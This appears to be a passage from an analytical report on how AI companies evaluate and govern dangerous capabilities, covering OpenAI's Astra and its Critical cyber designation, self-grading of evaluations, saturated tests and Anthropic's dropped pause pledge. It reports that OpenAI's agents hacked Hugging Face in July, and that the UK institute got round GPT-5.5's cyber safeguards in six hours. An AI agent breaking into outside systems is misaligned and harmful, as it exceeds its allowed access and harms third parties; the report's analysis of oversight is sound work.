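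On 7 August 2026 OpenAI had what it called preliminary evidence that Astra might have this ability. In *Research acceleration*, it did not publish test results for this ability or explain whether a July incident counted as evidence. In that incident, its agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

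The August evidence led OpenAI to confine Astra to research environments with higher security, which greatly slowed work on it. Within a week, the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Compute for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of all reinforcement learning compute, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

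On 1 September OpenAI formally classified Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers got access to the model's full abilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025 that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical models. Unless OpenAI had since done so privately, it had to design its response when it already had such a model.

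### The company marks its own work

Critics of both OpenAI announcements object that OpenAI does the measuring itself and has a commercial interest in the result. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) observes that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) calls the arrangement "a private company grading its own homework". Its example is GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model whose cyber safeguards the UK's AI Security Institute found a way around in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

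OpenAI replies that publishing its measurements informs the public, and it wants the law to require all leading companies to track their progress towards self-improving AI. Anthropic has gone further by giving METR internal data and interviews. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company also plans to embed outside evaluators with access similar to its employees'.

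This doesn't fully answer the objection, because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that details of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. The second reason is serious, but it also makes the case for hiding evidence of acceleration stronger as that evidence gets better.

### When tests can no longer rule a danger out

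A test can show that a model lacks an ability only if the model fails it. Most of Anthropic's AI research tests can no longer show this. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, models had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests by February 2026. Anthropic therefore based its finding on Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if all 16 had agreed that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher, a random sample of that size would still be compatible with about 17% of staff disagreeing. In July, the blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the tests were still saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes".

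Anthropic also rules out abilities by comparing models. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Sonnet 5 was below the AI research threshold because it scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This is reasonable, but it depends on Anthropic having been right about Mythos 5. The company also judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for helping to make novel biological and chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to a copy of its assessment in *Claude Fable 5*.

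Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so direct evidence has to come from inside companies. That is a good argument for measuring the pace of progress, but relying on internal evidence makes outsiders more dependent on the company.

Companies can instead apply safeguards when they *cannot rule out* an ability. OpenAI did this when it restricted Astra on preliminary evidence, more than three weeks before the formal designation. This rule is safer, but as models approach the maximum scores on tests, it will apply to almost every new model, including many that are not dangerous. Google DeepMind's extra tier reduces the burden of these false positives, because a model below the critical level gets a proportionate response instead of the full set of safeguards.

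Anthropic's wording for AI research reverses the burden of proof, since it reported that its measures did not *show* a twofold acceleration. With an interval as wide as METR's, this wording determines the result. If Anthropic had promised to act when it could not rule out a twofold acceleration, METR's figures would have required it to act.

### Changing the policy before the gate binds

A company can also rewrite its policy before a threshold restricts it. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed it to pausing its scaling or delaying new models whenever it could not keep up with its safety procedures. In February 2026, it dropped the pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

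Anthropic argues that a pause by one company alone would only change who leads. It has called instead for a way to verify a pause by several companies in several countries. The argument is persuasive, but it weakens the original promise most when competitors are close behind, which is also when a company has the strongest motive to neglect safety.

OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind warns in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

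Companies do sometimes stop work even when it sets them back. OpenAI did so for two weeks in the summer of 2026 because its agents had broken into another company. This was more than a month before it declared that any model had reached a Critical level. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when the company announced its research intern, OpenAI's chief scientist called for mandatory safety rules and urged AI companies to slow down voluntarily.
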